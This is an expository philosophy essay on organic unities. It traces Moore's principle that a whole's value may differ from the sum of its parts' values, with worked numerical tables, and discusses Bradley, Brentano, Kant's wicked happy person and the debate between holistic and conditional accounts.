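# Organic unities: when the value of a whole is not the sum of its parts

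## Parts, wholes and the cost of a missing element

An organic unity is a whole whose intrinsic value (the value it has in itself, apart from what it leads to) differs from the sum of the intrinsic values its parts have on their own. The English philosopher G. E. Moore introduced the idea in 1903 in value theory, the branch of philosophy that asks what is good and how good it is. For example, an ugly patch of colour can make a picture more beautiful, as Heathwood (2013) notes in *Organic Unities*, so adding up the beauty of the separate patches would misjudge the picture. Moral philosophers have looked for the same pattern in pleasures, punishments and lives. If it exists there too, losing one part of something good may reduce its value by far more than that part would be worth alone.

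That possibility lies behind the claim that a long-term future missing just one valuable element would lose most of its worth, even if it had all the others in full. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for something close to this in *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, though he thinks only some elements are that critical.

### Ends and means

Suppose someone asks why it is good to help people in need. One might answer that helping satisfies their needs and, if asked why that is good, that it perhaps brings them pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses this exchange to show that such questions must stop at something whose goodness does not come from the goodness of anything further. That thing has final value, which means it is good for its own sake. In this example, helping has value as a means.

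Things that are good only as means add nothing to the total value. If A is good only because it leads to B, and so on down to Z, all the value in the chain belongs to Z, and someone who found a shorter route to Z would lose nothing by skipping the steps between. Any test that removes an element therefore has to account for what that element causes. A society that lost its clean water would be far worse off, but only because so many final goods causally depend on water. Variety is a harder case. Some philosophers hold that a life of suitably different days is better than a life of identical ones. Heathwood reports the obvious reply that monotony causes boredom, and the badness of boredom may fully explain why the identical days seem worse. To find out whether variety has final value, one has to imagine the identical days without boredom and ask whether anything is still missing.

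Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, distinguishes being good for its own sake from being good in itself, which philosophers had long treated as the same. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake rather than as a means. It has intrinsic value, in the strict sense Moore came to use, if its value depends only on its internal properties and not on its relations to other things. Korsgaard's example of something with final but not intrinsic value is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which she thinks people can rightly value for its own sake because of the role it plays in their lives. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. An identical pen from the same factory would have the same internal properties but would not have been used to sign it.

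Not everybody accepts these examples. W. D. Ross would have said that the value belongs to the fact that the pan plays this role, and that this fact is valuable in itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, describe the disagreement as one over whether there are final values that are not intrinsic. The answer matters for parts and wholes. If a thing's final value can depend on its surroundings, a part may become better or worse on entering a whole. If final value depends on internal properties alone, the part keeps the same value everywhere, and any difference between the value of the whole and the sum of its parts' values must come from the combination.

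### What can be a part

Moore was not strict about what sort of thing can have value, and at different times he called books, the consciousness of things and the mere existence of things good. Later philosophers have been stricter, and some hold that only facts or states of affairs, such as *that Jane is pleased*, can have value. For most purposes the looser usage does no harm, provided one knows how the whole is being divided into parts.

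The parts of a state of mind can be a feeling and the thing the feeling is about. A life divides into days, and a population into lives. A future can be divided in at least two ways: by people, places and periods, or by kinds of good. The kinds of good might be those on William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which includes pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, peace, and adventure and novelty.

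The effect of removing a part depends on which of these divisions is used. Removing a day from a life leaves a slightly shorter life. Removing knowledge means imagining the same person living in ignorance, and deciding what she does with the hours she would have spent learning. Variety is not found in any single experience. There may be no good answer to what it would be worth with no experiences to vary, but one can still ask how much worse a life or a future is without it. The claim about the missing element concerns kinds of good, so it raises this last question.

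### What adding values means

According to Heathwood, the simplest theory of a life's value is that it equals the sum of the values of its days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of such a sum. A whole has three independent goods as parts, worth 10, 20 and 30, so the whole is worth 60. But the pairs of these goods are also parts of the whole, worth 30, 40 and 50, and counting them too would raise the total to 180. Anyone adding values must therefore first choose a set of basic parts and count each once.

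A deeper difficulty is what the plus sign stands for. Nebel's *The Sum of Well-Being* starts from length, where the answer is clear. Laying two rods end to end makes a rod whose length is the sum of theirs, so addition mirrors something one can do with rods. Temperature is different because two systems at 2 degrees Celsius have no "sum of temperatures" equal to 4 degrees. Adding people's well-being as one adds lengths would require a way of joining its bearers that works like laying rods end to end.

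Nebel lists five conditions that rods satisfy, two of which matter most here. Independence requires that if one rod is at least as long as another, attaching the same third rod to both cannot reverse the order. The Archimedean condition requires that however small the difference between a longer rod and a shorter one, enough copies of that difference will make up any given length, which excludes infinitely long rods. Organic unities threaten independence, since a third item may combine well with one thing and badly with another. Goods that no quantity of lesser goods can match threaten the Archimedean condition.

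He then tries joining stretches of time within a life, whole lives lived side by side or in sequence, and propositions about what is good for people. Each approach needs a highly controversial assumption about the good, and he leaves open whether a sum of well-being exists. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* rejects the comparison to length for value altogether. For intrinsic value, it prefers a model based on differences, in which the basic facts are about how much better one thing is than another.

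### The share lost

The size of a loss needs a definition that does not presuppose addition of the parts. Take the value of the complete whole and the value of the same whole with one element removed, both measured from a stated zero point. Then

share lost = (value of the complete whole − value without the element) ÷ value of the complete whole.

A future might have five equally important elements, such as knowledge, friendship, enjoyment, freedom and variety. Each has a level between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and the future is worth 100 when all five are at 1. If variety falls to 0 and the other four stay at 1, its value depends on the rule for combining the elements.

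| Rule | Value with all five | Value without variety | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: 20 points for each element | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Product: 100 times the five levels multiplied together | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Equal mixture: the average of the sum and the product | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Strict priority: variety outranks any amount of the rest | no finite number | – | no finite share |

Under the product rule, a single factor of zero makes the whole worthless, however good the other factors are. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* that the value of the future may behave roughly like a product of fairly independent factors. As an analogy, they describe a person for whom everything goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose overall well-being might be closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. The example supports the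 idea that one flaw can cause a disproportionate loss, but not a total one, because such a life is still worth a good deal. The person's bad factor is therefore low rather than zero. A factor of 0.4, for example, would reduce the product by 60 per cent.

No finite number of points can represent strict priority for variety. If variety were worth 99 points and the other four elements 1 point between them, losing variety would remove 99 per cent of the value. But enough extra friendship and knowledge could still outweigh variety, which strict priority rules out. A larger number would only increase the amount needed. Setting the loss at 100 per cent also fails, because a future without variety would then be no better than a future with nothing in it, and the four remaining goods surely count for something when variety is not at stake.

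Gambles make these percentages more concrete. Moorhouse and MacAskill use them to define amounts of value, with human extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. If the complete five-element future is the best feasible one, then under the sum the future without variety is exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the complete future with extinction otherwise. Under the mixture it is as good as a 40 per cent chance, so a person who cared only about outcomes should prefer a coin toss between the complete future and extinction. Under the product it is no better than extinction. If strict priority is extended to gambles, no probability makes the two options equally good, because any chance of variety, however small, is better than a guarantee of the other four elements, and a zero chance is worse.

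The share of value lost when an element is removed is that element's portion of the total only under the sum. If we remove each of the five elements in turn, restoring it before removing the next, the five shares add up to 100 per cent under the sum, 300 per cent under the mixture and 500 per cent under the product. When elements need each other, several of them can be responsible for the same value.

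A large loss is also weak evidence, by itself, that the value of one element depends on the others. In a plain sum with unequal elements, where variety is worth 60 points out of 100 and each of the others 10, removing variety lowers the total by 60 per cent, just as it does under the mixture. We can tell the two apart only by removing a different element. Without friendship, the plain sum is still 90, while the mixture again falls to 40.

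### Where zero lies

The percentages so far are correct only if a score of zero means no value. Suppose a life scores 100 on some numbering, and the same life without friends scores 80. Measured from 0, the loss is 20 per cent. But perhaps a life that scores 70 already has no value. Measured from 70, the value falls from 30 to 10, a loss of 67 per cent. The percentage changes even though the two lives and the gap between them stay the same.

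The same point applies to temperature. A drop from 20 to 10 degrees Celsius looks like a loss of half, but the same drop in Fahrenheit, from 68 to 50, looks like a loss of about a quarter. Measured from absolute zero, the loss is between 3 and 4 per cent, and only this figure does not depend on where someone chose to put zero.

Nebel collects rival proposals for an absolute zero in the value of a life. Zero might be the value of never existing, the level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, or the level of a life that never gets better or worse over time. These proposals can set zero at different levels, and some philosophers deny that comparing a life with never existing makes sense. Nebel objects that picking one of them is not enough to establish an absolute zero, since calling the freezing point of water zero does not make it absolute zero.

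Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at zero on their scale for whole futures. They acknowledge that any such scale is partly a matter of choice, since one can stretch the numbers or shift them all by the same amount without changing which gambles are better. This choice can greatly change how large a loss appears. On two of the moral views they use as illustrations, extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future is worth 1, and a pleasant future of a hundred billion free and happy people is worth 0.8, which is 20 per cent short of the best. The two views differ over the worst feasible future, which one puts at −1 and the other at −10,000. Measured from that worst future instead of from extinction, the shortfall is 10 per cent on the first view and about 0.002 per cent on the second. So "most of its worth" has to mean most of the distance between the complete future and a stated reference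 point, and extinction is the natural one to use.

Moving the zero does not affect dependence between elements. If friendship adds 20 points to a life that contains knowledge and only 5 to a life without it, moving the zero by 70 changes neither number. One can therefore be confident that the value of two goods depends on their being together without knowing what share of the value would be lost if one were missing. This is a reason to ask separately, in every case, whether the value of one element depends on another and how large the loss is when one is absent.

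## Awareness of a beautiful object: Moore's principle and its origins

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) thinks people will make gross errors in comparing goods if they assume that two goods together are always worth the sum of the two. His main illustration, in the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, is a person's consciousness of a beautiful object. Moore thinks this whole has great intrinsic value and consists of two parts, the object and the consciousness of it.

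If values simply added up, at least one of these parts would need great value of its own. The object does not seem to have it. According to Moore, a beautiful thing that nobody is conscious of has comparatively little value, and most people would give it none. Consciousness does not seem to have it either, because many conscious states, such as being conscious of a grey pebble, are worth very little. One could insist that consciousness is very valuable and that the pebble is bad enough to cancel most of its value, but pebbles are not bad. Moore needs only one object that is as close to neutral as possible and hardly worth being conscious of.

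Suppose being conscious of the pebble is worth 0.1 and the pebble itself is worth 0. If a whole is worth the sum of its parts, consciousness by itself is worth 0.1. If the unseen beautiful object is also worth 0.1, being conscious of it should be worth 0.2. Moore judges this awareness to be worth far more, perhaps 10. Neither part accounts for the remaining 9.8, so it must come from their combination.

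The argument relies on the judgements that unseen beauty is worth little, that awareness of a neutral thing is worth little, and that awareness of beauty is worth a great deal. Anyone who rejects one of these can still hold that the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Moore wavered about the value of unseen beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), he argues at one point in *Principia Ethica* that a world of mountains, rivers and sunsets would be better than an ugly world even if neither contained any minds. Later in the book he allows that beauty alone may have no value, and in *Ethics* (1912) he implies that it has none. This change does not weaken the example, because the less the unseen object is worth, the further the sum of the parts falls below the value of the whole.

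Pleasure is a bigger problem for Moore, because people usually enjoy looking at beautiful things but not at pebbles. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, would say that Moore has left out a part, and that this part has all the value. On this view, the object is worth 0, the consciousness 0 and the pleasure 10, so the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts after all.

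### Imagining a thing by itself

Moore answers the hedonist with a test, which he explains most fully in the book's last chapter, *The Ideal*. To judge whether a thing has intrinsic value, we imagine it existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would still be good. To judge how much value it has, we compare it with other things, each imagined in the same way.

Moore's isolation test considers a thing apart from everything it might lead to. A universe containing only clean water, for example, has nothing in it worth wanting. Moore thinks philosophers often mistake necessities for things that are good in themselves, and the test reveals this mistake.

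Moore also uses isolation against a subtler error, that of concluding that because one part of a valuable whole is worthless alone, the rest must have all the value. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century hedonist, had argued in roughly this way. He thought that a world without pleasure would have no value, so pleasure must be the only ultimate good. Moore replies that the conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true. Pleasure might be necessary for anything to have value, while awareness of beauty or love for another person adds more value once pleasure is present.

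Moore compares a certain amount of pleasure, existing alone, with an enjoyment that contains the same amount of pleasure and something else, such as the awareness of a picture. He judges some of these enjoyments to be much better than the bare pleasure and others much worse. The hedonist cannot explain the difference, since the amount of pleasure is equal. But she can deny that there is a difference, and Moore has no further argument against her. He holds in his preface that no evidence can prove or disprove a claim about what is good in itself. Considering things in isolation makes sure that both sides are answering the same question, but it cannot settle the answer when they disagree.

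Isolation is also easier to apply to a landscape, which can exist with nobody looking at it, than to the parts of a state of mind, which Moore goes on to separate. To appreciate a beautiful picture, a person must see its beautiful qualities, know that they are beautiful, and feel something appropriate to them. Moore asks what value the emotion excited by Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would have if the listener were conscious of neither the notes nor the relations between them, and he expects the answer to be little or none. Yet appreciation, which combines the emotion with the cognition, is one of the greatest goods he knows. The same emotion directed at something ugly often makes the whole state of mind very bad.

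I am not confident about this example, because it is hard to say what the emotion would be if it were not about the music. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, thinks Moore's analysis is mistaken for this reason. He argues that an emotion towards an object is a single thing, and that its object makes it the particular emotion it is. Whether the emotion suits its object is then a question about the emotion's internal character, and there are no separate values of feeling and cognition to add. If Hurka is right, appreciation may be just as valuable as Moore thinks without being an organic unity of feeling and cognition. His objection does not affect wholes made up of a state of mind and a thing outside it, since a beautiful object can exist without anyone's awareness of it.

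### Why a part keeps its value

Moore next compares parts with means. Both can be necessary for something good, but in different ways. If the laws of nature were different, people might get the same good without the means, and nothing of value would be missing. But the good cannot conceivably exist without its part, because what remains when the part is taken away is no longer the thing that had the value.

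It does not follow that the part itself is valuable. Moore compares this inference to concluding that, because there are two stones, each stone is two. A part may have no more intrinsic value than a means does. Nor does it gain any by joining something good, since "the part of a valuable whole retains exactly the same value" inside and outside it. On this view, a painting has the same intrinsic value in a dark cellar as on the wall of a busy gallery. It is still better for the painting to hang in the gallery, because there it belongs to a more valuable whole.

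Moore is so strict because he thinks that a judgement of intrinsic value, if true of one instance of a thing, must be true of every instance. Usefulness is different, since the same thing can have good effects in one place and bad effects in another. If a part's intrinsic value changed with its surroundings, intrinsic value would resemble usefulness. According to Hurka, Moore also assumes here that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties, though he did not state this explicitly until 1922. Hurka has found no clear anticipation of this assumption in earlier writers and thinks it was a mistake. The alternative is to let the part's own value change, which the case of the wicked person's happiness will test.

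### The arm and the body

Moore took the word "organic" from philosophers who admired Hegel. He thought they confused three different ideas when they used it, and he distinguished the three by looking at the human body.

Many organs depend on each other to survive, but this dependence does not imply anything about value, because two things can keep each other in existence when neither is worth anything in itself. A separate idea is that the body as a whole is worth more than the sum of its parts, and this is the only idea Moore wants the word "organic" to express. The patches of colour in a picture do not keep each other in existence, but one patch may be essential to the value of the whole.

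Moore thinks the Hegelians' favourite idea, that a part has no meaning or nature apart from its whole, contradicts itself. Anyone who says that this arm is part of that body must be able to think of the arm as distinct from the body, or he has said nothing about the arm. The Hegelian may point out that an arm cut off from the body is no longer the same sort of thing. Moore replies that the dead arm was never part of the living body. It shares some of the living arm's properties, and those have not changed. The living arm's other properties have not changed either, because the dead arm does not have them.

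Moore then applies the same thought to value. Someone might say that the living arm has great value as a part of the body and none by itself. Moore takes this to mean that the arm has no value but is part of something that does.

Moore's reply to the Hegelian seems convincing about the arm's nature, but it does not settle the arm's value. Philosophers who value Lincoln's pen for its own sake because of its history can agree with Moore that a thing's relations do not alter its nature, but still deny that its value depends on its nature alone. To rule out their view, Moore needs his separate assumption about internal properties.

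### Bradley and Brentano

The idea that wholes can be worth more than their parts predates Moore. Hurka finds it in *Ethical Studies* by F. H. Bradley, the leading British idealist. Bradley also anticipated Moore's reply to Sidgwick. In *Appearance and Reality*, he accepts that one may be able to show that everything else loses its worth when a certain factor is removed and regains it when that factor returns. But he says it is illogical to conclude that this factor is the only good thing.

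According to Hurka, Bradley accepted the principle because he thought the fundamental value was a kind of unity in diversity, so bringing two unified things together under a new relation creates more of it than there was before. He and other idealists also believed that when things combine, their separate identities and values dissolve in the larger whole, so the parts no longer have values of their own from which to calculate the value of the whole.

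Other philosophers relied on the principle without sharing this metaphysics. Hastings Rashdall thought that virtue had value only if the virtuous person took pleasure in it. On one reading of John Stuart Mill, reading poetry is worth nothing without pleasure, but a pleasant hour of poetry is better than an equally pleasant hour of pushpin, a simple game. Both views imply that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. In 1907, four years after Moore's book, Rashdall called the principle "a new and striking way of stating a very old truth".

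Franz Brentano held the opposite view. He presented his ethics in a lecture to the Vienna Law Society in 1889, and Moore came across the English translation only after finishing *Principia Ethica*. In his preface, Moore says that no other ethical writer he knows holds opinions so close to his own, but that Brentano "does not recognise, but even denies by implication" the principle of organic unities. Moore is saying only that something else Brentano believed is incompatible with the principle, not that Brentano considered it and rejected it.

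In his review of Brentano's book, *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1903), Moore identifies that belief as the principle that one thing can be better than another only if it contains more good parts or fewer bad ones. In the lecture, Brentano was inclined to treat this as a matter of what "better" means. His translator reports that he had since given up that position and no longer thought analysis alone could show that two goods are preferable to one. The translator does not mention Brentano giving up the principle itself, so Moore argues that it is false.

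The argument begins with a claim Brentano would accept, that a greater pleasure in a very beautiful thing is sometimes better than a smaller pleasure in the same thing. The two differ only in the extra pleasure, so by Brentano's rule the extra pleasure must be good in itself. But then a very great pleasure in something wholly but only slightly bad would be good on balance. If the bad thing counts for −2 and the pleasure for +5, the total is +3. Moore thinks that such a pleasure is a great evil, and worse than a smaller pleasure in the same thing.

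He does not conclude that pleasure is worthless. If pleasure is good in itself, adding more of it to the enjoyment of something bad adds a good part but makes the whole worse, so the value of the whole cannot be the sum of the values of its parts. If pleasure is not good, adding more of it to the enjoyment of something beautiful makes the whole better without adding a good part. Brentano's rule fails either way, provided Moore is right about both examples. Someone who thinks that a greater pleasure in something bad is less bad than a smaller one has no reason to give up the rule, though few people would find that view easy to believe.

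Moore added to Bradley's view a way to accept organic unities and still calculate value. The parts keep the values they had, the combination has a value of its own, and the total is the sum of all of these. Hurka regards this version of the principle as entirely new, and he credits Moore with showing that value can depend on how things are related and still follow rules. Thomas Baldwin has argued that accepting organic unities commits Moore to Bradley's metaphysics and hostility to systematic ethics, but Hurka sees no ground for either claim. Hurka has the stronger case, because one can say that two things are worth more together without supposing that either has turned into something else.

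### Putting numbers on the combination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses Moore's view as the formula *a* + *b* + *c*. Here *a* is the value of admiringly contemplating something beautiful, leaving aside whether it exists, *b* is the value of that thing existing with nobody contemplating it, and *c* is the extra value that arises when someone contemplates a beautiful thing that exists and causes the contemplation. Moore calls *c* the value of the whole "as a whole", and the sum is its value "on the whole".

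Taking away the real object removes both *b* and *c*. The person could still contemplate an imaginary landscape, and that contemplation would be worth *a*. In the table below, *a* is always 1 and *b* is always 0, so only the value of the combination changes.

| Value of the combination (*c*) | Total with the real object | Total without it | Effect of losing the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 90% of the value lost |
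| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | about 17% lost |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | nothing lost |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | value doubles |

The first two rows and the last all describe organic unities, and the principle is equally true in each. It implies that *c* need not be zero, but not whether *c* is positive or negative, large or small. We can fit the formula to any judgement by setting *c* to the value of the whole minus *a* and *b*. Someone who claims that losing one element would enormously reduce the value of the whole therefore has to argue for a particular value of *c*, and cannot rely on the principle alone.

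Moore does address *c* in this case. He imagines a single person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company that the person wrongly believes are real. He thinks a universe containing only this person would be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and company existed. It would lack those good things, and the person's false belief would by itself make it worse. Moore also judges that the difference in value between appreciating real beauty and merely imagining it is larger than the small value of unseen beauty, so *b* cannot account for the whole gap.

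His *c* is therefore positive and large. But he also insists that imaginary and even illusory enjoyments of beauty contain great positive goods, so *a* is large too. If both were 5, losing the real object would halve the value. Moore gives no numbers, and nothing he writes commits him to a loss of 90 per cent.

The size of the loss also depends on whether the person still believes that the object exists. Moore held that contemplating a beautiful thing is better than merely imagining it if one believes truly that it exists, and worse if one believes this falsely. If the false belief subtracts 0.3, then in the second row of the table an unnoticed loss of the real object lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.7, or by about 42 per cent instead of 17. Hurka suggests, however, that in some cases only the belief may matter, not its truth. A person who takes pleasure in what he believes to be another's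 pain seems no less bad if the pain turns out to be staged. If the enjoyment of beauty worked in the same way, an unnoticed loss of the object would leave *c* intact. Hurka thinks Moore may still be right about admiring good things that one knows to exist.

The claim that reality adds value is open to question when the alternative is art. Moore thinks the world would be better if we could replace the best representational paintings with equally beautiful real objects. Hurka calls this naive, since it suggests that nobody who can see the flowers at Giverny has any reason to look at Monet's paintings of them.

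A whole with more than two elements can have more values of this kind. Moore's account of appreciation has three elements: the feeling, the cognition of beautiful qualities, and a true belief that the object exists. He thinks each is worth little or nothing alone, the feeling and the cognition together are worth a great deal, and all three together are worth much more still. Adding the belief to only the feeling or only the cognition achieves little. So knowing what the belief contributes when combined with one other element does not tell us what it contributes when all three are present. With five elements there are 26 combinations of two or more, and in principle each could add or subtract some value of its own.

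### What the best world may leave out

Moore applies the principle to the best possible state of things, which he calls the Ideal. The Ideal need not contain every good. It would have to if values simply added up, since leaving out a positive good could only lower the total. Under Moore's principle, a whole that contains all the goods has the greatest sum of parts, but a smaller whole whose parts combine better may have more value. Moore even allows that the best whole might contain none of the goods we know, though he adds that nobody is entitled to assert this, because we cannot judge the value of things we cannot imagine.

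A few paragraphs later, Moore criticises philosophers for leaving things of very great value out of their descriptions of heaven. This is consistent with his earlier claim, as an example shows. Suppose that the enjoyment of beauty is worth 10, friendship 6 and the excitement of competition 4, and that combining beauty and friendship neither adds nor subtracts value. But competition spoils the friendships, so having all three subtracts 8.

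| What the heaven contains | Sum of the parts | Value of the combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, friendship and competition | 20 | −8 | 12 |
| Beauty and friendship | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Beauty alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Here the best heaven leaves out a positive good, competition. But a philosopher who described a heaven of beauty alone would still be mistaken, because leaving out friendship would not make heaven better. Moore thinks this is the usual mistake. Philosophers look for the single best thing and forget that two great goods together are often better than either alone, even when one is clearly inferior to the other.

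He needs much less evidence for this criticism than he would need to describe the Ideal. He thinks it is practically impossible to decide which whole is best, because a whole containing all the great goods would be so complex. But to show that a proposed heaven is not the best, he only has to find a better one. He can imagine adding friendship to it, changing nothing else, and ask whether the result is an improvement.

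To build an ideal out of known goods, Moore recommends including as many positive goods as possible and nothing bad or indifferent, unless adding one of the goods, or leaving out something bad or indifferent, seems to make the whole worse. Knowledge, for example, must be included because the highest goods contain it, even though Moore thinks it has little or no value by itself.

Moore is less careful about freedom. He complains that people who design utopias treat it as good in itself, when he thinks it is only a means, although perhaps nothing very good could exist in this world without it. Considering freedom in isolation may well show that it has no value alone. But by Moore's own principle, it does not follow that freedom adds nothing to the value of a whole. A friendship that two people chose freely might be better than one arranged for them, even if both felt the same to the friends.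 Moore would have to compare two such friendships to show that freedom is only a means, and he does not.

The same comparison could show that a heaven without freedom is less than ideal, but even the slightest improvement from adding freedom would be enough to show that. In the example, adding friendship raises the value of the heaven of beauty from 10 to 16. If it had raised the value only to 10.1, Moore's criticism would have been just as sound, though leaving out friendship would have lowered the total by only about 1 per cent.

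## The happiness of a wicked person: does the part change or does the whole add?

Moore's claim that a part keeps the same intrinsic value in every whole is easy to accept for the parts of a painting, but harder to accept for a cruel person's happiness. Happiness usually seems good in itself, yet many people would not think that a torturer's happy retirement makes the world any better.

In *From Kant's Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, a selection from his 1785 treatise, Immanuel Kant holds that only a good will, which does what is right because it is right, is good without qualification. He says that the unbroken prosperity of someone without a trace of good will "can never give pleasure to an impartial rational spectator". He infers from this reaction that a good will is the condition of even being worthy of happiness.

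Kant also says that happiness makes people proud and presumptuous if they have no good will to correct its influence. To leave such effects out of the example, imagine that the torturer lives alone on an island, where contentment makes him no crueller, his victims never hear of it, and nobody can take encouragement from it. A hedonist will say that the world is still better because he is content, and that the spectator's reaction is a habit formed by cases in which the happiness of cruel people does harm. Someone who agrees with Kant will say that the torturer's contentment improves nothing, or even makes things worse. The holistic and conditional accounts both try to explain Kant's judgement, but neither gives the hedonist a reason to accept it.

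### Two ways to reach the same number

Suppose that the torturer's wickedness is worth −8 and that happiness on its own is worth +5. The sum is −3, so his happiness makes things better than his wickedness alone would. Suppose instead that the correct total is −13. On Moore's holistic account, the happiness is still worth +5, but its combination with wickedness is worth −10, and −8 + 5 − 10 = −13. On the conditional account, which Korsgaard defends, this happiness is itself bad, worth −5, and −8 − 5 = −13.

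People want happiness as an end, but Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, explains on Kant's behalf that this does not prove happiness is good in every case. Its value may depend on a good will, and Langton considers three possible reasons. Happiness might help a good person do her duty, she might deserve it, or she might make it good by choosing it as an end. Langton thinks Kant's main reason is desert, whereas Korsgaard gives most weight to choice.

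The total depends on which reason one picks. If happiness gets its value from the choice of a person with a good will, a torturer's choice presumably gives it none. His happiness is then worth 0, and the total is −8, as it would be if he were not happy. A total of −13 requires his happiness to have negative value. An appeal to desert supports this figure better, since one can think it worse that a cruel person flourishes than that he feels nothing in particular.

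Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, names these possibilities. Following the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, he says that a whole can "defeat" the goodness of one of its parts by mitigating, nullifying or inverting it. The table applies these terms to the torturer's happiness and counts his wickedness separately, at −8.

| Effect of the wickedness | Conditional account: value of this happiness | Holistic account: value of the combination | Total on both accounts |
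|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | 0 | −3 |
| Mitigation | +2 | −3 | −6 |
| Nullification | 0 | −5 | −8 |
| Inversion | −5 | −10 | −13 |

The top two rows conflict with what Kant says about the spectator, because in both the torturer's happiness raises the total above −8 and so gives the spectator something to be pleased about. Nullification and inversion are both consistent with what he says.

### Why the totals always agree

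Hurka's *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998) shows that the two accounts agree in the table because they can always yield the same overall value. Let *a* and *b* be the values of two parts on their own, and let *T* be the value one judges the whole to have. On the holistic account, the combination itself is worth *c* = *T* − *a* − *b*. On the conditional account, one part can keep its value *b* while the other changes from *a* to *a* + *c*, so the two again add up to *T*. Conversely, if the parts change in value on entering the whole, the holistic account can treat the sum of those changes as the value of the combination.

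This holds for any *T*, so no judgement about the value of a whole can support one account over the other. Hurka points out that the accounts still differ about the nature of intrinsic value, which looks important. In Moore's strict sense, the intrinsic value of the happiness cannot change from +5 to −5 if the happiness itself is exactly the same. A supporter of the conditional account must loosen that sense or speak only of final value.

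She must also decide which part changes. The torturer's happiness could stay at +5 while the value of his wickedness fell from −8 to −18, and the total would still be −13. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* raises this problem for pleasure in another person's pain, since it is unclear why the pleasure should turn bad instead of the pain getting worse. Moore does not have to choose between them, because he assigns the extra badness to the pleasure and the pain together.

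Kant thinks a good will has its full worth in itself, whatever happens to it, while the value of happiness depends on the will. So in the torturer's case, the happiness changes in value. But Kant describes a villain's self-control differently. Self-control is usually a good quality, yet he says that a villain's coolness, besides making him more dangerous, "directly makes him more abominable in our eyes". One could say that the coolness has turned bad, that the villain's character has become worse, or that coolness and villainy make a bad combination. Kant's remark fits all three descriptions, and the total value is the same in each.

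### What the spectator should feel

Hurka thinks that, although the two accounts give the same totals, each expresses some evaluative views better than the other. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Moore, he argues that the holistic account better captures views about deserved pain. Many people think it can be good that a murderer suffers for his crime. On the conditional account, his pain changes from purely bad to purely good, so the right response is simple joy. But it seems better to mix satisfaction that he is getting what he deserves with sorrow that anyone is in pain. The holistic account explains why both feelings are appropriate, since the pain is still bad while its combination with the crime is good.

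A supporter of the conditional account can reply that the pain is bad for the murderer even if it is good that he suffers it, and that the sorrow is a response to what is bad for him. Zimmerman draws the same distinction when he says that a malicious pleasure might make the world worse while making the person who feels it better off. The reply is reasonable, but it needs two kinds of value to explain the mixture, while the holistic account needs only one. Moore could not have used this reply because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took "good for" a person to mean only what is simply good and located in that person's life.

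If feelings are a guide to where value lies, that should hold in the torturer's case too. On the holistic account, the torturer's happiness is still good, so the spectator should be a little glad about it, however dismaying the combination is. But Kant's spectator is not glad at all. The test that supports the holistic account of deserved pain therefore seems to support the conditional account of undeserved happiness.

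This support is modest, because Kant chose an extreme case, a being with no feature of a good will who prospers without interruption. Most people could be glad that a petty swindler is enjoying the sunshine and still resent his getting away with it. Kant's sentence may also describe only the spectator's overall reaction, which could include a little gladness outweighed by other feelings.

Hurka applies the two accounts to several other views, including views about posthumous achievement. Suppose a scientist spends forty years on a theory that other people prove correct after she dies. On the conditional account, the later proof makes her years of work worth more. On the holistic account, the work is worth what it always was, and the extra value belongs to the whole made up of the work and its later success. Someone who thinks that success redeems the years of effort will probably find the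 conditional account more natural. The holistic account better suits someone who thinks that nothing can now change what those years were worth, but that it is good for such efforts to succeed.

### Dancy's argument from reasons

In *Are there organic unities?*, Dancy (2003) argues for the conditional account from what he considers an essential link between values and reasons. He calls his view "value holism", though Hurka uses "holistic" for Moore's account. To apply this link to the torturer, suppose that a button on a distant island would make him content. If his contentment were good, there would be some reason to press the button. If there is no reason to press it, his contentment is not good, although the same contentment in a kind person would be, so its value varies with the context.

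Moore could answer that there is a reason to press the button, but a stronger reason not to. Pressing it would produce a good worth +5 and a bad combination worth −10, for a total of −5. On the conditional account, pressing it would just produce something worth −5. Changing the rest of the example will not distinguish the accounts, because someone choosing for the best compares totals, and the totals always agree. The dispute is over whether a reason in favour is absent or outweighed. The only sign of an outweighed reason would be something like a twinge of regret at leaving the button alone, which brings the argument back to the spectator's feelings.

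Moore's defenders also appeal to the link between values and reasons. Campbell Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, argues that keeping the value of each part constant preserves a necessary connection between the two that Dancy himself endorses. Since both sides appeal to such a connection, it cannot settle the dispute until they agree on what the reasons are reasons for. If they are reasons for bringing about complete states of affairs, there is no need to give each part a separate value in its context.

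### Brown's model and Fletcher's reply

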